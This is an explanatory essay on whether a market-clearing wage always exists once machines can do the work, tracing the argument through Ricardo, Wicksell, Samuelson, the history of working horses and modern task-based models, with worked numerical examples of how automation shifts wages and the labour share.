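# Is There Always a Market-Clearing Wage When Machines Can Do the Work?

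## What is a market-clearing wage, and how could it fail to exist?

The market-clearing wage is the wage at which employers want to buy as many hours of work as people want to sell, so everyone who wants a job at that wage has one. Standard economics assumes that such a wage exists and that competition pushes pay towards it. People without work offer to work for less, which makes hiring cheaper, and employers take on more of them. It is less clear that this still holds when a machine can do the same job, or that a person could live on the resulting wage.

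The question is pressing because software has become good at office work. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 AI models on 690 workplace tasks. The best agent (a model that carries out a task by itself) completed 43% of the tasks in 2024, and the best in 2026 completed 97.7%. One newer model beats the 2024-era GPT-4 at about a hundredth of the cost. Real jobs are still harder than test tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on actual work at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

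### Why employers hire, and why people work

An employer's demand for labour depends on how much output one more unit of work would add, which economists call the marginal product of labour. In an example from the University of Hawaii's *The Theory of Labor Markets*, a firm's first worker adds four units of output, the second three, the third two and the fourth one. Each unit sells for $4, so the workers add $16, $12, $8 and $4 in revenue. The fourth worker may be as able as the first, but adds less because four people have to share the same equipment.

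Suppose the wage is $10, and a firm's first worker would bring in $16, the second $12 and the third $8. The firm hires two workers, because the third would cost more than he or she brings in. If the wage drops to $7, the third worker becomes worth hiring. A firm that can adjust hours rather than whole workers will hire until the last hour brings in as much as it costs. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, writes this textbook condition as W = P · ∂F/∂L, meaning that the wage W equals the price of output P times the marginal product of labour ∂F/∂L. The condition assumes a competitive firm, one too small to influence the wage or the price of what it sells.

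Both workers get $10, including the one who brings in $16. The wage therefore depends on what the last hour of work adds, and it can be low even in an economy that produces a lot.

On the other side of the market, each person has a reservation wage, the lowest wage at which they prefer working to not working. CORE Econ's *Putting the wage-setting model to work*, a unit of an online economics textbook, gives it as

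w_r = τ(b + a) + (1 − τ)v

Here b is the unemployment benefit, a is the value the person puts on being out of work, v is what they could expect from another job, and τ is the share of future time they expect to spend without a job. Someone who would find a new job quickly has a small τ and holds out for something close to v. In March 2026 the New York Fed's *SCE Labor Market Survey* (2026) put the average American reservation wage at a record $84,762 a year, or about $41 an hour for full-time work. That is more than anyone needs to stay alive, so it presumably reflects the other jobs that respondents think they could get.

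### A market with 100 workers

Suppose 100 workers are each willing to work for $12 an hour or more, but not for less. Employers' demand is L = 200 − 4w, where w is the hourly wage and L is the number of workers they want. Setting L to 100 gives a market-clearing wage of $25. Rearranging the equation as w = 50 − L/4 gives the marginal product in dollars, so the first worker adds almost $50 an hour and the hundredth adds $25. Together the 100 workers add $3,750 an hour and earn $2,500, so employers still profit.

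Now suppose software takes over part of the work and demand shrinks to L = 140 − 4w. The hundredth worker now adds only $10, so employers will hire all 100 only if the wage falls to $10. At a wage of $12, they hire 92.

Suppose instead that demand shrinks to L = 40 − 4w. Even the first worker now adds less than $10, so employers hire nobody at $12. At a wage of zero they would want only 40 people, because supervising and equipping a forty-first would cost more than that person produces. Employers would hire all 100 only if someone paid them $15 an hour for each worker.

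| Demand for labour | Wage at which employers want exactly 100 people | People hired at $12 | People wanted at $0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L = 200 − 4w | $25 | 100 (employers want 152) | 200 |
| L = 140 − 4w | $10 | 92 | 140 |
| L = 40 − 4w | none above zero | 0 | 40 |

### Four claims that people confuse

Someone who doubts that there will always be a market-clearing wage may mean that no positive wage employs everyone. The market with L = 40 − 4w is an extreme case of this. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is pessimistic about pay but still holds that a job can always be "created" for a person who will accept an arbitrarily low wage or none. This is true as long as one more worker adds something, however little, but employers in this market would not take a forty-first worker even for free.

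It is easier to defend the claim that a clearing wage exists but lies below the subsistence wage, which just buys what a person needs to stay alive. If the $12 is the subsistence wage and people with no other income take whatever work they can get, then with L = 140 − 4w the market clears at $10, and everyone has a job that pays too little to live on. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call this "weak economic redundancy" and show that it can happen even if machines can't do everything. They imagine an economy that needs one worker to switch on the machines each morning. Production would stop without any worker, but a second would add almost nothing, and competition for the job would hold the wage down.

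Korinek and Juelfs distinguish this from the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. They agree that falling wages lead employers to create new jobs, but they are concerned about what those jobs would pay.

Whether people can live on their pay depends on the real wage, which is the wage measured by the goods it buys. If machines make food and housing cheaper, so that staying alive costs $9 an hour instead of $12, then a $10 wage is enough. Korinek and Juelfs accept this, but they expect wages to fall faster than the cost of subsistence if machines keep improving, relative to people, at turning energy and raw materials into output. Starvation used to keep wages from staying below subsistence. As Barnett describes, when workers starve, the supply of labour shrinks until pay recovers; in the example, it would recover to $12 once eight people had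 died. Machines that fully replace workers would remove this floor, because the number of machines could keep growing at a wage on which no person could survive.

The $12 may instead be a legal minimum or the least that people will accept, rather than what they need to survive. Either way, employers hire 92 of the 100 people when demand is L = 140 − 4w, but whether the other eight are involuntarily unemployed depends on the reason for the $12 wage. If the law sets it and all 100 would have worked for $10, the eight are involuntarily unemployed in CORE Econ's sense, because they want a job at the going wage and cannot get one. If $12 is their reservation wage, they are indifferent between working and staying at home, and the market has cleared by the textbook definition.

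That definition gives a strange result when demand is L = 40 − 4w. At a wage of $11, employers want no workers and nobody wants to work, so supply equals demand at zero. D'Orlando, in *Technological Unemployment in the Era of AI*, uses the term "full unemployment" for a market in which the equilibrium wage is below subsistence, so that nobody accepts it, or in which no firm will hire at a wage above subsistence. D'Orlando points out that standard theory would have to count the same market as fully employed, because everyone without a job is choosing not to work at the equilibrium wage. Knowing that some wage balances supply and demand is therefore not very informative without also knowing how high it is and how many people work at it. CORE Econ makes a related complaint that calling unemployment "voluntary" blames workers' demands when the wages on offer may be too low.

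Finally, there may be a clearing wage that people would accept, but the market does not reach it because wages or workers adjust slowly. If demand falls from L = 200 − 4w to L = 140 − 4w while employers go on paying $25, they want only 40 people instead of 100. Of the 60 who lose their jobs, 52 would still have work if pay fell to $12. Employers often avoid pay cuts. In interviews recounted by CORE Econ, the economist Truman Bewley found that they feared the damage to morale. This kind of unemployment can end as wages and workers adjust, but that adjustment does not help people whose clearing wage is too low to live on.

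Real labour markets never clear completely, even without AI. According to CORE Econ, the world unemployment rate has been between 5 and 6% for most of the past 30 years, partly because finding a suitable job takes time and partly because firms pay enough to make employees afraid of losing their jobs. An unemployment rate of a few percent is therefore not evidence that machines have changed anything.

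### One occupation or all of them

So far the 100 workers could be a single occupation or a whole workforce, and the difference matters a lot. If they are paralegals who review contracts and could earn $20 an hour in other jobs, their reservation wage is $20. When demand for contract review falls to L = 140 − 4w, 60 of them stay at $20 and 40 leave for other jobs. Those who stay lose $5 an hour, whereas paralegals with no alternative would have lost more than twice as much. The 40 who leave will push pay down a little in the jobs they move to. Zhu argues that the cost of computing puts a ceiling on wages for tasks that AI can do, but that this need not cause unemployment, since people may move to tasks where AI complements them.

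It is hard to predict how a given occupation will fare. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) begins with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two jobs that looked very similar 40 years ago. Computers seemed likely to make both obsolete, but the two occupations fared differently. A long decline for one group also doesn't imply a decline for everyone. Korinek and Juelfs cite earlier work by Autor on less-educated American workers, many of whom have seen their real wages stagnate or fall in recent decades.

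If demand falls everywhere at once, the $20 jobs disappear as well. In CORE Econ's formula, v drops and τ rises, so reservation wages fall towards what people can get without a job. The market then clears more easily because people will accept less, though the clearing wage is no easier to live on.

### Low wages and low incomes

A person can have a low wage without having a low income. Someone who works forty hours a week at $10 an hour earns $400, and a weekly dividend or benefit of $80 would raise their income to what they would earn at $12 an hour. Barnett makes the same distinction, saying that wages could fall below subsistence while people live well on dividends, government payments and charity.

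People need some way to get that money, though, and most working-age people now get their income mainly from work. Korinek and Juelfs warn of "mass misery" if labour becomes redundant and neither widespread ownership of capital nor public benefits replace wages. They think the difficulty would be distributing output rather than producing it, since machines capable of replacing everyone would produce more than ever.

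Income from other sources can also raise wages by reducing the number of people who want to work. Suppose all 100 people receive enough to live on and 40 of them stop working. If labour demand is L = 140 − 4w, the wage for the remaining 60 rises from $10 to $20. Korinek and Juelfs note that a more generous welfare system could lift the marginal product of labour back above subsistence in this way. But if labour demand is L = 40 − 4w, the wage stays below $10 however few people want to work.

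Employment can therefore fall for good reasons. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar describes a *Wall Street Journal* survey in which five economists predicted net job losses from AI, eight predicted no change and two predicted growth. Chandar, one of the five, took the question to be about the long run, perhaps 50 years, and expects people to work less mainly because they will be richer. If the government paid everyone a million dollars a year, fewer people would work and most would be better off. Chandar compares such people to European aristocrats of the 18th and 19th centuries, whose rents made them rich without raising their pay for an extra hour of work.

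Wages help distinguish the two kinds of decline. When people stop working because they can afford to, employers have to compete for the remaining workers, and pay tends to rise. When employers need less labour, pay tends to fall, or jobs disappear first if employers are slow to cut pay.

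## What did earlier economists conclude about machines and the demand for labour?

In the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1821), David Ricardo gave up his earlier opinion that labour-saving machines benefit everyone. His new chapter, "On Machinery", began an argument that was still going on in the 1980s. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) connect his change of mind with his work on a parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws (England's system of relief for the poor), where he saw the consequences of power looms in the cotton industry. They also quote a letter from the same year in which Ricardo wrote that nobody would demand labour if machinery could do all the work.

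Ricardo at first thought that workers displaced by a machine would find other work. Suppose a new machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, while demand for stockings only doubles. Some stocking makers lose their jobs, but the capital that used to pay them still exists, and its owner will use it to hire people to make something else. Money wages stay the same and buy more, because goods are cheaper. Ricardo later came to think he had overlooked the possibility that the owner might turn the capital that paid wages into a machine.

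### Ricardo's £20,000

Ricardo imagined a capitalist with £20,000 who produces food and other necessities. The capitalist has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends the other £13,000 on wages. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000, or 10% of the £20,000.

One year the capitalist sets half of the workers to building a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500, but only £7,500 of food and necessities instead of £15,000. He consumes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for the next year's wages. He is no poorer, since his £7,000 of buildings and tools, the £7,500 machine and the £5,500 for wages still add up to £20,000. He also still makes £2,000 a year. But at the old wage he can employ only 42 people for every 100 he employed before, and Ricardo called the others "redundant".

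Ricardo distinguished between a country's gross produce (everything it produces in a year) and its net produce (what landlords and capitalists have left after paying for labour). In his example, the net produce stays at £2,000 while the gross produce falls from £15,000 to £7,500. The capitalist cares only about the £2,000, and cheaper goods may let him buy more with it, but the workers live on the gross produce. Ricardo wrote that his mistake had been to assume that the two always rise together. He now thought workers were right to believe that machinery often harms them.

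Ricardo did not want governments to discourage machinery, though. Cheaper goods would let capitalists save more from the same profit, and those savings would in time employ people again. A country that rejected machines would drive its capital abroad, and that capital would then employ nobody at home. Hollander (2019) remarks that Ricardo seems to take both sides even within a single chapter. Ricardo explained that he had described a sudden invention to make the principle clear, whereas real inventions arrive gradually and mostly absorb new savings, not money that already pays wages.

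A bigger difficulty is that nobody in the example takes a pay cut or offers to work for less, even though more than half of the workers lose their jobs.

### Wicksell's ten estates

In lectures first published in 1901, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell asked what would happen if they did. He imagined ten equal estates, each with 100 workers who earn 500 shillings apiece. Each estate produces crops worth 100,000 shillings, so its owner keeps 50,000 after wages. One owner then finds a method that needs only 50 workers and brings in 77,500 shillings. His estate produces less than before, but after paying 25,000 in wages he keeps 52,500.

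The 50 people who lose their jobs compete for work on the other estates, which pushes the wage down to 450 shillings. At that wage each of the other nine owners takes on five more workers, the fifth of whom adds 460 shillings, and the first owner takes back five, so everyone is working again. Every owner now makes 55,150 shillings, whichever method he uses, so nobody else has a reason to switch. Total output is 1,001,500 shillings, slightly more than the original million.

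Wicksell concluded that Ricardo was wrong about output but that workers could still lose. In this example, the workers lose 50,000 shillings in total and the owners gain 51,500. Humphrey (2004), in *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*, summarises Wicksell's view as being that innovation preserves jobs and benefits everyone if profit-sharing accompanies it.

Wicksell thought it was a mistake to assume that every healthy person must be able to live on work alone. A society might produce enough for everyone while the marginal product of labour was too low to support a worker, and he added that this could happen under socialism too. Wages could also stay below subsistence indefinitely if something else made up the difference, as poor relief did in much of England around 1800.

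If a worker needs 500 shillings to live, the ten owners could give each of the 1,000 workers the missing 50 shillings and still have 1,500 shillings more between them than before the invention. If a law held the wage at 500 shillings instead, all ten owners would gain by switching to the new method, and half the workers would have no job. If the owners then had to support those 500 people at the same standard, they would keep only 275,000 shillings, compared with the 500,000 they started with. Wicksell therefore argued that landowners who had to support the poor anyway would do better to let wages fall and top them up. But nothing in the market makes owners pay the supplement, so it depends on charity or the state.

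Wicksell also connected Ricardo's chapter with the unemployment of his own time. His manuscript stayed unpublished until Jonung (1981) presented it in the *Economic Journal*, in *Introduction to "Ricardo on Machinery and the Present Unemployment"*.

### What Samuelson vindicated

Wicksell's calculation keeps the number of workers at 1,000. Ricardo assumed instead that population grows or shrinks until wages return to subsistence. The American economist Paul Samuelson (1988), in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, showed that with this assumption Ricardo's conclusion follows even if the labour market clears. Rent and interest rise, but population and total wages fall by more, so the gross product shrinks. Samuelson repeated the verdict in 1989 in an article called *Ricardo Was Right!*

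Wicksell's estates can illustrate the difference, again with 500 shillings as the subsistence wage:

| | Before the invention | Wage falls, population stays the same | Population shrinks until the wage is back at 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People employed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Wage (shillings) | 500 | 450 | 500 |
| Total wages | 500,000 | 450,000 | 250,000 |
| Owners' income | 500,000 | 551,500 | 525,000 |
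| Total output | 1,000,000 | 1,001,500 | 775,000 |

Once the other 500 people have died or left, the market clears at a living wage and nobody is unemployed. Samuelson also used a more extreme case, a robot that lasts for one period and does exactly the work of one man. If such a robot costs less than a worker's subsistence, no employer will pay a worker enough to live on, and on Ricardo's assumption robots eventually replace all the workers. Samuelson used this case to argue against Wicksell's belief that a profitable invention cannot lower total output if the market is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing.

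So Samuelson showed that Ricardo's logic holds, given Ricardo's theory of population. Some historians of economics doubt that Samuelson read Ricardo correctly. *Professor Samuelson on Sraffa and the classical economists* (2007) argues that Smith and Ricardo allowed for unemployment in normal competitive conditions, and calls Samuelson's interpretation of the machinery chapter "highly questionable". If that is right, the people Ricardo described as redundant may simply be out of work.

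The population theory no longer describes rich countries. Clark (2006) documents in *A Farewell to Alms* that English birth rates fell sharply from the 1890s although incomes were rising. A fall in wages today would presumably not shrink the workforce enough to restore pay, especially where benefits keep people alive. Wicksell's outcome, in which the same number of people earn less, is therefore more relevant.

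Wages can also fall permanently without Ricardo's theory of population. Hoon (2019), in *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines*, adds robots that are perfect substitutes for people to a growth model with a constant population. Owners can convert ordinary machines into robots and back, and do so until both earn the same return. Without robots, wages would rise as owners accumulated machines, because each worker would have more of them to use. With robots, owners put part of their new capital into more robots, so the amount of ordinary machinery per worker, counting robots as workers, never increases. The wage drops as soon as robots are profitable and stays at the lower level, although the economy keeps growing. Hoon finds that wages rise when robots instead make people more productive, so the permanent fall depends on the robots being substitutes.

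### The wage of a horse

Ricardo gave another example, in which horses take the place of machines. A farmer employs 100 men and finds that the food of 50 of them would produce more if he fed it to horses. He replaces those 50 men, and they become redundant unless his income grows enough to employ them as well. The English economist Nassau Senior generalised this example in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830). He allowed that machinery could lower wages in only two cases. One was Ricardo's, in which workers build machines instead of producing goods for workers. In the other, a machine uses up more of the goods workers would have consumed than it produces.

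A century later engines replaced the horses, but steam power had at first increased the demand for them. Railways took over long-distance haulage, while horses still pulled wagons over short distances, ploughed fields and worked in mines. The Victorian Web reports that London had 11,000 horses in 1800 and 200,000 in 1900, and that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.5 million in 1910. An observer in 1900 could have concluded from the growth so far that machines increased the demand for horses.

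The internal combustion engine then took over most of the work that horses still did. Clark says the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell to less than 2 million by 1924. Working Animals, a history site, gives the same 1901 figure for all of Britain and says that half of those horses worked on farms. The figure seems more plausible for Britain, because the agricultural census counted only about 1.16 million horses of all kinds in England that year. According to Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census*, the number used for agriculture in England fell by 30%, from 843,624 in 1901 to 588,160 in 1931.

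Clark argues that there was always a wage at which all these horses could have stayed in work, but that it was too low to pay for their feed. Feed was expensive. Revs Institute's *Been There, Done That* estimates that each American working horse needed five acres of farmland, or about 130 million acres for the 26 million horses it counts in 1910. An owner whose horse earned less than it cost to keep would sell it for slaughter or stop breeding replacements.

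Clark's "always" may be too strong. A horse also needs a driver, a harness and a stable, and once a lorry can do the job, the horse may cost more than it brings in even if its feed is free. It is then like the forty-first worker, whom employers would not take at a wage of zero. But Clark's main point does not depend on this. Later economists answered Ricardo by saying that if employers can substitute easily enough between labour and capital, every kind of labour has a positive marginal product, so full employment is possible. Clark accepts this argument but finds it of little practical use because it doesn't guarantee any particular level of wage.

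In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human workers would lose their importance in production, as horses had after tractors arrived. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) uses this comparison to challenge the common argument that displaced workers will find new work because machines lower prices and consumers spend the savings on other things. The same argument would imply that horses were guaranteed enough work to cover the cost of their feed.

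### Where people differ from horses

People can retrain, and those who move to jobs where they add more value will earn more. Clark attributes the continued demand for unskilled workers to their ability to handle objects skilfully and deal with other people. Horses, which had neither ability, moved from long journeys to short ones, but this helped them only until engines could do the short journeys too. Retraining likewise protects wages only as long as there is enough work that machines cannot do as cheaply. Clark warned in 2006 that cheaper computing might eventually take away the value of both abilities.

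In one respect, people are worse placed than horses. When horses were no longer worth their upkeep, owners bred fewer of them, and those that remained could cover their costs in the jobs where horses were still useful. Breeders thus carried out Ricardo's adjustment. People whose wage falls below subsistence can survive with support from relatives, savings or the state. That is better for them, but it means that competition among them can hold the wage down.

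Owning property mainly affects people's income. It raises wages only if the returns lead some people to stop working. A person can own land, shares or robots and live on the returns, whereas anything a horse produced beyond its feed went to its owner. The worry in Equitable Growth is therefore about people who own no property.

Voters can tax the owners of machines to pay for the kind of supplement Wicksell had in mind, which raises incomes without changing the marginal product of labour. They can also set a minimum wage, but this helps only those who keep their jobs. Or they can have the government hire people, and Ricardo had noticed how much this affects the demand for labour. If the government taxes away £500 that he would have spent on furniture and books and spends it on soldiers during a war, the demand for men rises. When the war ends, the returning soldiers push wages down.

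Workers' role as consumers protects their wages less than many people suppose. When wages fall and profits rise, the owners have more to spend, so employers can still find buyers for their products without paying decent wages. A person with no income adds nothing to demand. Wages depend on whether the people with money buy things that take a lot of labour. Ricardo thought that workers should want the rich to spend on servants instead of fine clothes and furniture. Wicksell considered the same possibility and doubted that spending on luxuries would do more than soften a fall in wages, particularly if the luxuries came from abroad.

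## Why can wages rise while machines take over part of the work?

In the 18th century, 80 to 90% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do. Machines took over most of that work, yet real income per worker is about 25 times as high as it was then, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). Workers still receive about two-thirds of national income. In the long run, most workers have benefited from machines, although Ricardo and Wicksell showed that a profitable machine can leave workers worse off.

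Economists usually explain this by dividing work into tasks. In Autor and Thompson's example, a plumber diagnoses problems, estimates costs and orders supplies as well as fixing pipes. Machines tend to take over some tasks and leave others, and the wage then depends on what the remaining tasks are worth.

### How a task passes from people to machines

In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model, an economy produces output by completing many tasks. Employers give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and processes ten invoices an hour costs $3 per invoice. An employer will give the task to software that costs $2 per invoice, but will use software that costs $4 only if the clerk's wage rises above $40 an hour.

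*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the same kind of model, in which a machine does a task when ψ_k/r ≥ ψ_ℓ/w. Here ψ_k and ψ_ℓ are the amounts of the task that a machine and a worker can do in an hour, r is the machine's hourly rent and w is the wage. Each side is the amount of the task that a dollar buys. If tasks are ordered by how good machines are at them compared with people, machines do every task up to some boundary and people do the rest, and automation moves that boundary.

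Moving a task from people to machines has a displacement effect, because people have fewer tasks to do and a smaller share of employers' spending goes to wages. It also has a productivity effect, because cheaper production increases output, which requires more of the tasks that people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, add a reinstatement effect, which comes from new tasks that suit people better than machines.

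The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. Displacement lowers the labour share, new tasks raise it, and the productivity effect raises output per worker. The wage rises if output per worker grows by a larger percentage than the labour share shrinks.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, employers always spend 1% of their costs on each, and people do 65 of them, so the labour share is 65%. Machines then take over one more task. The labour share drops to 64%, which by itself lowers the wage by 1.5%. If the machines halve the cost of the task, output rises by about 0.7%, and the wage falls by about 0.9% overall. If they cut the cost by 90%, output rises by about 2.3% and the wage rises by about 0.8%. The wage stays the same if the machines do the task for about a fifth of what people cost. These figures assume a fixed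 stock of machines, so using more of them for one task leaves fewer for the others.

Machines that are only slightly cheaper than people are therefore the most dangerous to wages. AI Frontiers agrees, and says workers should hope that AI beats them "by a mile" at whatever it takes over. But a machine that improves gradually starts out only slightly cheaper. Jones and Tonetti find that the switch itself adds nothing to productivity, because employers switch when the machine and the person cost the same. Workers lose the task at that point, and productivity rises later as the machine keeps improving. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, improving existing machines in this way increases the demand for labour, and so does building more machines.

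New tasks for people can offset the displacement. If a new task replaces one that machines did, the labour share in the example returns to 65% and the wage rises with output. Autor and Thompson note that American statistical agencies did not recognise the job of web designer before 1990 or data scientist before 2018. They also warn that new work usually benefits people other than those who lost the old work, and that it may not arrive fast enough. Acemoglu and Restrepo's analysis of industry data suggests that it sometimes doesn't. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, a weaker reinstatement effect from new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

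### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones points out that today's desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) recounts his explanation, which starts with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. One type of seal, the O-ring, failed, and the quality of the other parts could not make up for it.

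Tasks are weak links of this kind when they are gross complements, meaning the elasticity of substitution between them is below one. The elasticity measures how easily one input replaces another when their relative price changes. If it is low, employers still need the other tasks even when one becomes very cheap.

Imagine an economy of 100 workers in which everything requires both desk work and hands-on work. Each worker can do one unit of either in an hour. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can follow the simple formula

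Y = D × H / (D + H)

where D is the number of units of desk work and H the number of units of hands-on work. Each unit of output sells for $100. Without machines, the best arrangement is to have 50 workers on each task. They produce 25 units an hour, worth $2,500, and everyone earns $25.

Then software that does desk work becomes available for $16 a unit. All 100 workers move to hands-on work, and employers rent software until another unit of desk work adds only $16 to revenue, which happens at 150 units. Output is 150 × 100 / 250 = 60 units, worth $6,000. The software costs $2,400, which leaves $3,600 for the workers, or $36 each. If the price of the software falls to $1.60 a unit, employers use 691 units of it and the wage rises to $76.

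| Price of a unit of desk work done by software | Units of desk work | Value of output per hour | Spending on software | Wage | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No software | 50 | $2,500 | $0 | $25 | 100% |
| $16 | 150 | $6,000 | $2,400 | $36 | 60% |
| $1.60 | 691 | $8,735 | $1,105 | $76 | 87% |

The wage rises because desk work has become plentiful and hands-on work is now the scarce input. Even if software were free, the wage could not exceed $100, because 100 units of hands-on work can produce at most 100 units of output.

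The wage cannot fall in this example because employers can rent any amount of software at a fixed price. They use it only if it saves money, and competition passes the saving on to the workers, who are the only scarce input. In the example with 100 tasks, the machines were scarce too, so their owners could gain at the workers' expense. The two-task example also assumes that every desk worker can switch to hands-on work immediately and do it equally well.

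The wage would rise here even if the tasks were gross substitutes rather than complements. With an elasticity of 2, software at $16 would raise it more, to $57, but the labour share would drop to 22% and keep falling as software got cheaper. With complements, employers spend a smaller part of their budget on software each time its price falls, so the labour share recovers after the initial drop.

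*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. The model combines American firms' use of the technology in 2023 with the trend in computing costs. Real wages rise throughout, while the labour share first falls and then recovers. The effects are modest, as one would expect from a single technology, with output about 7% higher by 2075.

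When machines make one step of production cheap, most of the final product's price can come from the other steps. AI Frontiers reports that American farmers sell corn for about 10 cents a pound, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing, packaging and shops, which still need a lot of labour.

### How easily can one task replace another?

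Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, lower than the 0.5 in the example. They base it on studies of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, rather than estimating it directly. A literature review gives an average of 0.3 for this broader elasticity, and two other studies find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks, because employers can replace labour with capital partly by moving whole tasks to machines, which should make the broader elasticity higher.

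Their other evidence is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although chips now hold around 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, employers would have spent a growing share of their budgets on it. The decline is good evidence that computing has so far been a complement to other inputs, but it comes from machines that could do far fewer tasks than current AI.

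A low elasticity limits what automation can add to output. Jones and Tonetti work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a fraction s of costs. Output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ = 0.5 infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by 50%, or by 18% with their preferred σ of 0.3. The formula leaves the other tasks unchanged, so it does not count what displaced workers would produce after moving to them. In the two-task example it gives a doubling of output, to $5,000, whereas output approaches $10,000 once the desk workers have moved.

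Jones and Tonetti also estimated how far automation has gone by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in various industries and judge when machines took over each one. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Capital's share of income rose much less, from 35% to 42%. One would expect this if cheaper machines keep reducing the cost of the tasks they already do.

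Jones and Tonetti estimate that private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if machines had taken over no more tasks after that year. Workers would have received almost all the income, but the total would have been much smaller. So wages have risen partly because machines kept taking over more tasks. The 87% depends heavily on the assumptions, and falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, but this minimum drops to 0.1 if automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT judged.

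### Simple tasks and expert tasks

A rise in the average wage is a poor guide to what happens in a particular occupation. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% over about 40 years while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment rose by 175%.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over. Accounting software did the filing and basic arithmetic, leaving clerks with complicated reconciliations that fewer people could do. Scanners and inventory systems did the tracking and pricing calculations that had required training, leaving workers to count and stock shelves, which almost anyone could do. Pay rises when machines take over an occupation's simple tasks, because fewer people qualify for the work that remains,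 and falls when they take over its expert tasks, because more people qualify and compete for the job. In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) gives ride-hailing as an example of work that no longer requires expertise but is still done by people.

To test this more widely, Autor and Thompson followed 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured expertise by the vocabulary in task descriptions, assuming that rare, specialised words indicate specialised knowledge. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), its wages rose by 18%, and when expertise fell, wages fell in proportion. Employment moved in the opposite direction from wages.

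These are changes in the average pay of occupations, and individual workers may have fared differently. Average pay rises when the less skilled clerks leave, even if nobody who stays gets a raise. Automation's effect on an occupation can also reverse. Amazon's inventory systems made warehouse work simpler, but Autor and Thompson expect the company's robots to make the remaining jobs more technical, better paid and scarcer.

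The same task can be simple in one occupation and expert in another. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a large part of an editorial assistant's skill, so software that proofreads could make the professor's remaining work more valuable and the assistant's less valuable. Counting the tasks AI can do is therefore not enough to predict whether pay in an occupation will rise or fall.

### When more intelligence adds little

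Today's AI is much better at desk work than at physical work. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that this limits how much even extremely capable AI can add. They divide the economy into intelligence tasks, which someone could do remotely, and physical tasks, which require being present. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they require. AI can write better lesson materials, but a teacher still has to use them in the classroom, and each improvement in the materials helps less than the one before.

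The two-task example has the same property. When software becomes ten times cheaper, employers use more than four times as much desk work, but output grows by only 46%. Kording and Marinescu support the general claim with evidence that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful and that adding researchers yields ever smaller advances. This evidence is suggestive at best, since differences among people may be a poor guide to AI that can do things no person can. Their evidence that computers have added only moderately to economic growth is more relevant.

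Saturation does not guarantee that wages keep rising. In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, the stock of AI is fixed, and wages first rise and then fall as AI takes over more intelligence tasks. Workers crowd into physical work, where they share limited equipment. If the stock of AI instead doubles every six months, output grows enough for wages to rise throughout, levelling off some time after AI has taken over all the intelligence tasks. Kording and Marinescu therefore favour investment in physical equipment, which makes workers who move into physical jobs more productive.

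Robots could do the physical work too, but Kording and Marinescu assume that robots will improve much more slowly than software, as they have in the past. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers the possibility that AI and advanced robots together could do every task more cheaply than people. Output would then no longer depend on how much hands-on work people can do. Robots that took over only some physical tasks could still raise wages by making the remaining ones scarcer. But in the two-task example, a robot that did all kinds of hands-on work for $50 a unit would keep the wage from rising to $76, because no employer would pay a person more than the robot costs.

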